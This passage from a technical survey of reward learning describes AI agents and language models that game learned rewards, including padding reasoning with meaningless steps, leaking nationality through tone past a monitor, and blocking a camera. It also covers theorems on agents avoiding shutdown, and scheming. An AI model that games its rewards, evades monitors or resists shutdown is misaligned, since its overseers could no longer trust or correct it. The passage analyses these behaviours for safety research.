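Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this result. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximizes the average proxy reward earns a true reward of −1 per step. Their proof requires ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², which for β = 0.1 means a prize of more than 900. The calculation above shows that the failure can happen with far smaller prizes.

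A program might end up with such a proxy by fitting partial returns to one-step clips. By the second theorem, described in the previous section, it can then learn V plus a constant as the reward.

The third theorem puts the first two results together. In the three-state example, fitting the reward in this way gives an agent that earns −1 per step whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

For ε = 1/100, the right-hand side is about 1.01. The trip to the goal is worth making only if M exceeds 1, so the method fails for almost every prize worth pursuing, even though the person's values are exactly right and the program has unlimited data.

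Longer clips reduce the problem, because a person counts the terminal value once however long the clip is. Suppose the program compares T steps in the intermediate state with T steps in the common state. The person's scores for the two clips differ by −T + 18.63, so the fitted rewards of the two states differ by −1 + 18.63/T. This difference is 17.63 for one-step clips, 0.86 for ten-step clips and −0.25 for 25-step clips. If the other rewards are correct, ten-step clips still produce an agent that stays in the intermediate state, but 25-step clips don't.

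### Where the conditions occur

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

They expect many complex environments to have both, but they haven't proved a general theorem. They also warn that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V\*. A neural network might mix value into the reward in some states but not others, so a single β may not describe the mixture.

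Their main real example comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. A trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can do that only once, but it can collect the learned reward for being at the top of the ladder at every step. Van Roy credits this example to the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Marklund and colleagues trace it to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which lists Montezuma's Revenge among the games added to those in the 2017 paper.

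Ibarz and colleagues fitted rewards for nine Atari games by partial return, using comparisons of 25-step clips (about 1.7 seconds). They then froze the reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than those trained while feedback continued. They learned to exploit loopholes in the frozen models, so the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

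Anticipated reward may not have caused all of these failures. In most of the experiments, a program replaced the human annotator and compared clips by their actual game reward, which excludes any reward expected later. The frozen models probably came from such runs, because Ibarz and colleagues chose the best of several runs and ran each human experiment only once. A network trained on accurate labels can still generalize badly. In some runs, they also added automatic labels that ranked any clip of an expert's play above an early clip of the agent's. Training on those labels could lead a model to reward every state on the expert's route, which would produce conflation without a human annotator.

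The experiments with human annotators fit the explanation better. Ibarz and colleagues told annotators to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but the annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. These preferences created "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

In Private Eye, the agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and collected learned reward without catching him. Sometimes it jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward function also rewarded near misses, and they consider that a separate error.

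Handwritten rewards can fail in the same way. In a boat-racing game, designers rewarded an agent for hitting targets, and the agent drove in circles hitting the same ones instead of finishing the lap. In a 1998 study, an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for getting closer to its destination, and it learned to ride in circles.

Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist treats obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion for gradually longer periods. If its learned reward function rewards short periods of resistance, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets more reward by repeating the early exercises forever. In the second, a person wants an AI system to shut down, and the learned reward function rewards steps towards shutdown. The system can keep collecting that reward only by staying on.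 Here the incentive to stay on comes from an error in the reward itself, whereas in most arguments about shutdown, staying on is a means to some other goal.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

Some learned rewards include values without causing harm. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by partial return. The program then learns the optimal advantage, which is the negated regret of each step, and uses it as the reward. Unlike the one-step scores at the start of this section, the advantage subtracts the value of the state where the step begins. In the corridor, every step to the right has an advantage of 0, and stepping back from cell 3 to cell 2 has an advantage of −3.61. Walking back and forth between these cells now loses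 3.61 each time, so the agent goes to the prize.

Using the advantage as the reward works in general because the best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all other actions have negative advantages. No policy can therefore total more than 0, and a policy reaches 0 only by always choosing best actions. This holds for any discount factor. Using the advantage also makes learning easier, since the immediate reward shows which action is best. In 100 simulated environments, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the advantage as its reward than with the true reward.

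But a learned advantage is only approximate, and comparing clips of equal length doesn't reveal a constant added to every step. If the program's advantage estimates for the corridor are all 3 too high, staying at the wall in cell 0 forever is worth about 16 and walking to the prize is worth 10, so the agent never finishes.

For tasks without discounting, Knox and colleagues trace this problem to loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. If a loop has a positive total reward, an agent in a deterministic environment can earn unlimited reward by repeating it and will never end the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task even when it should continue. They tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, comparing an agent that maximized the sum of learned advantages with one that took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed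 differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

The same account helps explain a 2015 study by Mark Ho and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues describe. In the study, people often gave feedback on how good an action was, and a program that treated this feedback as reward could learn to stay in states with no real reward. If people give good moves positive numbers instead of 0, a loop with enough good moves can have a positive total.

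Knox and colleagues brought the best action's learned advantage closer to 0 by including clips that continue after the task has ended, where every step earns 0, but some error remained. They conclude that taking the action with the highest learned advantage is simpler and safer than using the advantages as rewards, provided that people choose by regret. All the comparisons in their experiments came from simulated people who did. However, advantages depend on the environment. If someone builds a shortcut through the corridor, the old advantages no longer identify the best route, whereas the true reward would still be correct.

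Knox and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots trained on human comparisons. Developers usually treat each reply as a complete task, which amounts to setting γ = 0 even when the conversation continues. This is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, since a reply can affect later turns. If the score is an advantage, it already accounts for those turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct.

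### Step-by-step scores for language-model reasoning

Developers also use learned scores to train language models to solve mathematics problems. A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a written solution, whereas checking only the final answer gives one reward at the end. Despite the name, many of these models estimate a value rather than a reward.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common automatic method to produce training labels. A language model writes eight completions of each partial solution, and the last step of the partial solution is labelled correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer. The label is therefore an optimistic estimate of the chance of eventual success. If each completion has a 20% chance of succeeding, the step still has an 83% chance of being labelled correct.

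An estimate like this is useful for deciding which partial solution to continue. But if the training reward includes the sum of the estimates, a model can increase its reward by writing more steps. Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer a reward of 5 and added the score of every step, which is at most 1. Six unnecessary steps that score 0.9 each would add 5.4, more than the reward for a correct answer.

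Their model learned to exploit this. It wrote many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. In one example, the meaningless steps scored only between 0.12 and 0.20, but there were enough of them to bring the total to about 146. On the MATH benchmark, the original model answered 24.9% of questions correctly. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. Adding the step scores lowered it to 11.2% after one pass through the data, and accuracy fell further after that.

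Gao and colleagues propose two remedies:

- **Clip** subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and one that scores 0.7 earns −0.2, so extra steps can't add reward.
- **Delta** subtracts the next step's score from the current one. The later scores cancel, so when training adjusts a step, it counts only that step's own score and whether the final answer is correct.

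With both remedies, accuracy on MATH rose to 31.4%. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Compared with training on correct answers alone, the combination improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points on five models and reduced it by 0.4 on the sixth. The remedies prevented the collapse, but the step scores added little to accuracy.

### Using the worst step

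*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum of step rewards with their minimum. Its process reward model learned from human labels of whether each step is correct, so its scores are not strictly estimates of future success. Summing them causes a similar problem, because extra steps that look correct still raise the total.

Suppose the steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7, and the third contains the mistake. Summing the scores from each step onwards gives 1.9, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.7, so even the mistaken step has a positive total. With the minimum, the first three steps each receive −0.5 and the last receives 0, because it comes after the worst step. Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by weighting low scores much more heavily than high ones, which lets them keep the rest of the training code unchanged.

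A 7-billion-parameter model trained with sums learned to write steps that discussed the problem without solving it. Training collapsed by training step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to about 30. With the minimum, the model averaged 49.3, slightly more than the 48.3 of a model trained on verified answers, and on one benchmark it reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps.

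However, the minimum only delayed reward hacking. At about step 270, the model began to give irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you.", or empty ones. The scoring model's input didn't show whether more steps would follow, so it gave these replies high scores. This resembles adding a terminal value after a trajectory has truly ended, when there are no future rewards to estimate. Cheng and colleagues report the best saved version of each model, so the benchmark results don't include this later decline.

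Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Almost all of this gain came from AMC23, where the score rose from 60 to 82.5. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by less than one point. These results are therefore better evidence that a few verified answers stabilize training than that they make the model more accurate.

### Rewarding changes in the score

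Another option is to reward each step for how much it raises the estimated chance of success. Suppose the chance is 0.5 before the model starts and 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 after its three steps. The steps earn 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05. When the solution ends, the estimate drops to 0, which subtracts 0.95, and a correct answer earns 1. The total is 0.5 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. This is potential-based shaping, so all the estimates cancel except the one at the start, and errors in them can't change which policy is best.

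The table compares the methods by the total they add to the reward for a correct answer. The first solution is the one above. The second adds ten unnecessary steps, each scoring 0.9, before the last step. The third is wrong, but each of its three steps scores 0.99.

| Method | Correct | Correct with ten extra steps | Wrong but convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.55 | 11.55 | 2.97 |
| Clip at 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
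| Delta | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Changes in the estimate | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All the methods except the sum remove the gain from extra steps. But Clip, Delta and the minimum still score a convincing mistake higher than an honest solution with one uncertain step, so the reward for a correct answer has to be large enough to outweigh the difference. Only the method that rewards changes in estimated value adds the same amount to all three trajectories. It can speed up learning, but it can't make up for having no way to check the answer. If the designer leaves out both the final drop in estimated value to 0 and the reward for a correct answer, the model gets more reward by making its last step look promising.

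*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes process reward models as a direct application of potential-based shaping, which guarantees that the best policy stays the same, and rates them as harder to hack than models that score only the final answer. This overlooks that the guarantee covers changes in a single estimate, not the estimates themselves, as Gao and colleagues' results show. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is more cautious and warns that a model trained on scores for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. It uses the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct as the reward. This is never positive, so extra steps can't raise the total, but it creates an incentive to write fewer steps.

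Later results are mixed. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports no useful training signal from any of the many step-reward designs it tried, which included scores from another language model and rule-based checks of intermediate results. The tests covered three model sizes and two datasets, and designs that seemed plausible for one kind of problem didn't carry over to another. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists newer methods that smooth the scores with temporal-difference training, learn from the gain that a partial solution provides, or make the reward for reasoning about code depend on whether the code runs correctly.

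### Detecting and repairing conflation

A designer can look for conflation before training an agent by searching the learned reward for profitable loops. If an agent could earn more than the intended policy by circling or waiting near a goal, which the task doesn't reward, the learned reward probably includes value. During training, the clearest sign is that the learned reward rises while an independent measure falls, as happened in the Atari games and at step 270 in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Other errors in the reward can cause the same pattern, so the designer also has to check where the agent spends its time.

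Refitting the program to clips twice as long gives a more specific test. The fitted reward for waiting at the top of a ladder should stay about the same if it is a true reward, but shrink if it is estimated value that the program has counted as reward. The designer can also block the route from the ladder to the key and collect new comparisons. If the top rung mattered only as a way to reach the key, its fitted reward should disappear.

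In a test environment with a known reward, the designer can estimate β by fitting the learned reward as a · r + b · V\* plus a constant and calculating b/(a + b). A poor fit would confirm Marklund and colleagues' caveat that real errors aren't simple mixtures, and β then wouldn't reliably predict how the agent will behave.

The most direct fix is to fit a terminal value with the reward and discard it afterwards, as in the previous section. This has to separate value from reward very well, because in the three-state example an agent still fails if 7% of the value remains in the reward. If the designer has only an estimate of value, it is safer to reward changes in the estimate, or to use it to choose one step at a time, than to add it up over a trajectory. Correcting individual states by hand is less reliable because, as Marklund and colleagues point out, the agent may settle on another intermediate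 goal after the designer corrects one.

Continued feedback can also help, as Ibarz and colleagues found, but the clips must be long enough. Suppose the three-state agent is stuck in the intermediate state, and a person compares ten steps of this with ten steps in the common state. They score the first clip at −10 + 18.63 = 8.63 and the second at 0, so they almost always choose the clip of the stuck agent. The 18.63 is the value they assign to the last state, because they expect the agent to move on to the goal as soon as the clip ends. The stuck clip scores below the other only when the clips last 19 steps or more. The researcher could use longer clips, or tell the person that the agent won't move on.

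## Checking what the discount and horizon lead a capable agent to pursue

Even when the reward contains no estimated value, an agent can spend its time on things that earn no reward in themselves, such as money, spare parts or staying switched on, because they help it collect more reward later. How much effort it puts into them depends on γ and the horizon, so the designer can work out some of the consequences before training.

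### When preparation pays

Suppose an agent has to choose permanently between two plans. It can receive a reward of 1 per step starting now, or spend ten steps preparing without reward and then receive 2 per step. With discount factor γ, starting now is worth 1/(1 − γ) and preparing is worth 2γ^10/(1 − γ). The agent therefore prepares if 2γ^10 exceeds 1, meaning γ is above about 0.933.

More generally, k steps of preparation that multiply later rewards by m are worthwhile if mγ^k exceeds 1. To double its rewards, an agent with γ = 0.99 would prepare for up to 68 steps and one with γ = 0.999 for up to 692. When the gain is smaller, the same amount of preparation requires a higher γ. If a robot needs 200 steps to fetch a second battery that raises its rewards by 10%, the robot will fetch it only if γ is above about 0.9995.

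A small change in γ can have a large effect if the agent can prepare repeatedly. Suppose it can double its future rewards up to five times, with each doubling taking ten steps without reward. Each round multiplies the value of its plan by 2γ^10, so if one round is worthwhile, all five are. With γ = 0.93 the agent starts collecting reward immediately, while with γ = 0.94 it first goes 50 steps without reward and then collects 32 per step.

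None of this depends on what the reward is for. An agent rewarded for deliveries and one rewarded for proving theorems might spend those 50 steps the same way, and someone watching couldn't tell which was which. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

### Options, power and shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into theorems. They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

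POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

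An action that leads to more options is also more likely to be optimal. Suppose a passage on the left leads to one room where the agent can stay forever, and an equally long passage on the right leads to two such rooms. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, then swapping the rewards of the two passages, and those of the left room and one of the right rooms, makes going right strictly better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a counterpart that favours right, but some that favour right have no counterpart that favours left.

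The size of the difference depends on γ. At γ = 0, only the rewards in the passages count, so left is best for half of the ways to assign a given set of different rewards to the states. As γ approaches 1, only the rooms count, and left is best for a third of the assignments. If the left room represents shutdown and the right passage leads to 99 rooms, this share falls to one in a hundred.

Turner and colleagues prove that, for every γ, the action with more options is optimal under at least as many assignments of the rewards as the other action. Their proof requires its options to contain an exact copy of the other action's options, and few environments are that symmetrical. A looser condition is enough for agents that maximize average reward, because only the states where the agent ends up matter. For these agents, most assignments of the rewards make it optimal to avoid shutdown if the agent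 could settle in at least two other states.

The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others. An action that leads to more power can also be less likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time.

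### From optimal agents to trained ones

Designers don't choose rewards at random, and training rarely produces an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) addresses the second problem by showing that an agent doesn't have to be close to optimal to tend to seek power. It is enough that the process that produces its decisions is "retargetable", meaning that changes to its parameters, such as which states have high rewards, can easily redirect its choices.

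Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply this result to an agent that has learned a reward function during training. They assume that training picks at random from all the reward functions that would explain the agent's behaviour in training. The agent then reaches an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or continue. The training data does not constrain the rewards of the states ahead, so swapping those rewards gives another function that fits the data.

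The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward of a state that the agent can keep revisiting. The agent collects the shutdown reward once but can collect the other repeatedly, so after the swap it prefers to continue. This works if the discounted number of visits to the other state exceeds 1. For a state that the agent reaches after 10 steps and never leaves, γ must be above about 0.824. If the state is 100 steps away, the threshold rises to about 0.966.

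If n states pass this test, at least n/(n + 1) of the possible reward functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Suppose one state is 10 steps away and 99 others are 100 steps away. At γ = 0.9 only the nearest state passes, so the guaranteed share is one half. At γ = 0.97 all 100 pass, which raises it to 99%.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and call for work on how likely they are to hold. One important assumption is that no reward is negative, so continuing never lowers the agent's total reward. This assumption fails in the five-cell corridor, where every ordinary step gives −1 and the walker therefore hurries to the end of the task. The theorem also requires that the agent can't return to any state it visited in training.

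Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a different step in the argument. Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may not pursue it, because doing so can conflict with its other goals. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, since he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would seek power even if that meant disempowering humanity, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems of Turner and colleagues establish this.

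In a trajectory score, concern for other people has to appear in the reward, and whether it restrains the agent can depend on γ. Suppose that seizing a resource adds 0.1 to the reward at every step forever, but incurs a one-time penalty of 50 for the harm. The discounted gain is 10 when γ = 0.99 and 100 when γ = 0.999, so the penalty deters only the less patient agent. A penalty applied at every step while the harm lasts would grow with the gain as γ rises.

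*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but that the idea may be of limited use for prediction, because in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options. The paper argues that the idea is probably more predictive for agents that have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

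### Three kinds of short-sightedness

If patience encourages an agent to gather resources, a designer might try to make it short-sighted by lowering γ, by shortening the horizon and leaving out the terminal value, or by shortening the horizon and keeping the terminal value. The table shows how each change affects the choice between starting now and spending ten steps preparing first. The last row gives a far-sighted agent for comparison.

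| Agent | Start now | Prepare first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, unlimited horizon | 10 | 7.0 | Start now |
| γ = 0.99, 15 steps, no terminal value | 14.0 | 8.9 | Start now |
| γ = 0.99, one step plus exact V | 100 | 180.9 | Prepare |
| γ = 0.99, unlimited horizon | 100 | 180.9 | Prepare |

The one-step planner gives both plans the same scores as the far-sighted agent, because the number of steps searched doesn't matter when V is exact. Errors in V can lead the planner to choose much worse plans, as the bounds in the section on the horizon show. But a short search doesn't make an agent short-sighted if V accounts for long-run rewards, as it does in TD-MPC2.

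Lowering γ also has a different effect from cutting off the horizon. With γ = 0.9, the agent would still prepare if the reward exceeded about 2.9 per step. With a 15-step horizon and no terminal value, it would not prepare for any reward, however large, if preparation took 15 steps or more.

An agent that ignores the future completely is often useless, since most tasks require some preparation. The designer may therefore want to keep a terminal value but control where it comes from.

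### Approval as a terminal value

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine a one-step horizon with a terminal value that people supply. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For each action, the agent gets the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which estimates how much the action improves its future prospects:

r_MONA(s, a) = r(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

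Training ignores everything the agent earns later, as if γ were 0, so the only incentive for foresight comes from the approval r^A.

Suppose the overseer values states by V. An action that leads from s to s′ improves the agent's prospects by γV(s′) − V(s). Since V(s) is the same for every action available in s, the agent ranks its actions by r + γV(s′), which is the trajectory score for a single step. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that adds up the rewards of several steps before the approval, which matches the score for a longer segment. The one-step version never adds approvals from different steps, so it avoids the conflation described in the previous section.

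Approval differs from an ordinary terminal value in its source. When a program learns V from experience, V rises for any state that leads to more reward, including reward the designer didn't intend to give, whereas approval rises only if the overseer expects the action to help. Using approval is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn undeserved reward that no single step would earn.

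Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments they built to encourage such hacks. In two of them, they trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In these tasks, MONA used the same rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could affect how the model learned to carry out the first.

In the programming task, the model writes test cases for a problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model rewards the tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, sometimes with the same answer for every test, so trivial code could pass them. It scored well on its own tests and badly on hidden ones. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones. Farquhar and colleagues had told the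 model it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected how it learned.

In the loan task, the model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, which the monitor didn't catch. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model's accuracy didn't change, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

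In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. The loan task therefore provides good evidence about the effect of a short horizon but little about the effect of approval.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, tests approval more directly. An agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The researchers built the approval from the value function of a policy that does the task honestly. Agents with a longer horizon learned to block the camera, but the fully myopic agent didn't. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon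 length gave good performance without hacking.

Approval stops working as a safeguard when it depends on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the result as the approval. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this influenced the frozen copy's decisions. Designers usually improve V by comparing it with the returns an agent actually earns. Here, that correction lets the agent learn the hack again, because the measured returns include the reward the hack earns.

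An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less of the measured reward, and it is unlikely to discover good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder until after the game. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that contains the expected answers, and the agent still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

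An agent can also do the intended task less often when a program has to learn the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the original results for a neural-network agent, which hacked in 91.5% of episodes with ordinary training and did the task as intended in 99.9% with MONA. Heath then replaced the exact approval with a learned one, the predicted probability of honest behaviour minus that of hacking. His best agent never hacked but did the task only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have needed more training. His predictor also learned from examples labelled as hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognize the hack.

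Approval also reflects the overseer's false beliefs. The person who thinks the corridor wraps around would approve of stepping left from cell 1 and then against the wall in cell 0. An agent trained on this person's approval would walk to the wall and stay there. Marklund and Van Roy's fitting method avoids this by discarding the person's V and calculating a better one. MONA keeps the person's V on purpose, because a better one might favour plans that the person can't check. The choice between them depends on whether the designer worries more about people's mistakes or about plans that people don't understand.

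### Whether goals end with the episode

Training with a short horizon removes one incentive to plan ahead, but the trained network may still have long-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could develop a character that leads it to pursue hacks its training never encouraged. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. It defines an episode as the period in which consequences can affect how training changes the model.

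Training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the episode, and it penalizes a model that gives up reward within the episode for something later. Carlsmith notes that this argument applies equally to episodes of a month and of five minutes, since even a month is very short compared with the distant future. But a model with long-term goals may perform well because it expects good performance to serve those goals, and then training has nothing to penalize.

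Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make lasting goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them gets more practice predicting distant consequences, and it might develop goals about some of these. He calls part of this a hazy intuition that he doesn't know how to justify.

He also considers using short episodes to teach long-term goals. A company that wants a model to maximize next year's profit can't wait a year to score every attempt, so it might reward the model when its behaviour seems likely to lead to profit. This reward resembles MONA's approval. If the training works as the company intends, the model ends up caring about results that come long after the episode, even though no reward depended on them. The model might instead learn to care only about the company's assessments.

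Such assessments may also fail to distinguish between goals. A manager might recognize that a model's actions will probably make the company successful in three years, without being able to tell whether they will also harm other people. A reward based on the actual results could take that harm into account. Carlsmith worries that a company relying on assessments could instil a long-term goal it didn't intend. But if the assessments are accurate and hard to manipulate, pursuing the intended goal earns about as much reward as anything else, so a model with that goal gains little by gaming its training.

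The argument is conceptual, and Carlsmith's discussion includes no experiment that measures how often such goals arise. The argument shows that the γ used in training describes which consequences affect the updates, but the trained model may weigh the future differently.

### Planning against a learned score

A stronger planner is also more likely to exploit errors in the learned reward and V. Beren Millidge, in the post on learned utilities mentioned in the first section, argues that a planner acts as an adversary to its own utility model because it searches for the plans with the highest estimates. These include plans unlike anything in the training data, whose estimates may be much too high.

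As a planner compares more plans, it becomes more likely to choose a bad one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose one plan is worth 3, the rest are worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among ten worthless plans averages about 1.5, so the planner usually picks the good plan. With a million worthless plans, the highest estimate averages about 4.9, and the planner almost always picks a worthless one.

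Millidge concludes that if a planner pushes its utility model far enough, noise in the model will make the agent's actions incoherent rather than direct them toward some alien goal. This is partly reassuring, because the accuracy of the utility model would then limit how much harm the agent could do on purpose. Millidge also expects learned utilities to generalize about as well as an agent's other abilities, since both would come from similar networks trained in similar ways.

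A reply to the post disputes the claim about incoherence. Optimal decisions are coherent for any utility function, even a broken one, so the agent would probably keep functioning while pursuing something bizarre. For example, a utility function that came to depend on sensor readings instead of the things they measure would still give the agent a stable goal.

Which of them is right depends on the kind of error. If the errors change every time the agent replans, it may keep switching between worthless plans and finish none of them. If the errors stay the same for particular states, the agent will head for the same overrated state every time. The Atari agents in the previous section consistently did this, which favours the reply.

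*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if the learned reward has a systematic bias, a better model of the environment can lead to worse outcomes, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

Millidge suggests that designers could make the utility model estimate its own uncertainty and stop the planner from simply choosing whatever scores highest. The agent would then have almost no preference between actions when it is far from the training data, which Millidge considers almost certainly safe. But whether indifference is safe depends on the situation, since a car that steers at random is not safe. Penalties on uncertain plans also have to be moderate, as the TD-MPC2 results showed.

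### When the value function and the policy disagree

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past it to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal.

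The researchers then examined the value function, V, separately from the policy. Across 950 images from the game, V was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. V had therefore learned to predict reward from the end of the level.

The policy had learned to move right rather than to seek the end wall. The researchers changed the wall so that the agent could walk through it. V was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed V would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The coin, the wall and the direction had always coincided in training, and V and the policy had learned different ones.

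This matters to a designer who adds a planner to a trained agent, because the same agent could run through the wall when its policy acts alone and stop at it when a planner uses V as the terminal value. Inspecting V doesn't reveal what the policy will do, and even a correct V wouldn't guarantee that the policy pursues the right goal.

In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. During training, chests were twice as common as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were instead twice as common as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They sometimes tried to reach the pictures of collected keys that the game displayed in a corner. The reward contained no error, but the agents had learned to treat keys as something like a goal in themselves.

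More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels made the agents go for it much more often. But rare levels have little effect on average reward. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always misses it there loses an average of only 0.01 reward per level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their largest expected regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible result, instead of maximizing the average. In the example, the rare level would then count at its full loss of 10. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can result from approximately maximizing the average but not from approximately minimizing the largest regret. In its experiments on small grids, current regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, although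 they didn't always find the policy that the theory requires.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers planners that propose targets and evaluate them with a learned estimator. A better estimator can reject some of the wrong targets, particularly those that only seem reachable. But it would accept the end of a CoinRun level, because the agent can easily reach it.

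Thorstad doubts that these failures reveal much about more advanced systems, because the agents are simple and trained on narrow tasks. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it explained why that would be a mistake. He expects broader training to make such errors rarer and less extreme. The answer shows that GPT-4o understands the game, but goal misgeneralization concerns what an agent does with its understanding. A designer can test this by separating the goal from whatever accompanied it in training, then recording where V is highest and where the agent goes.
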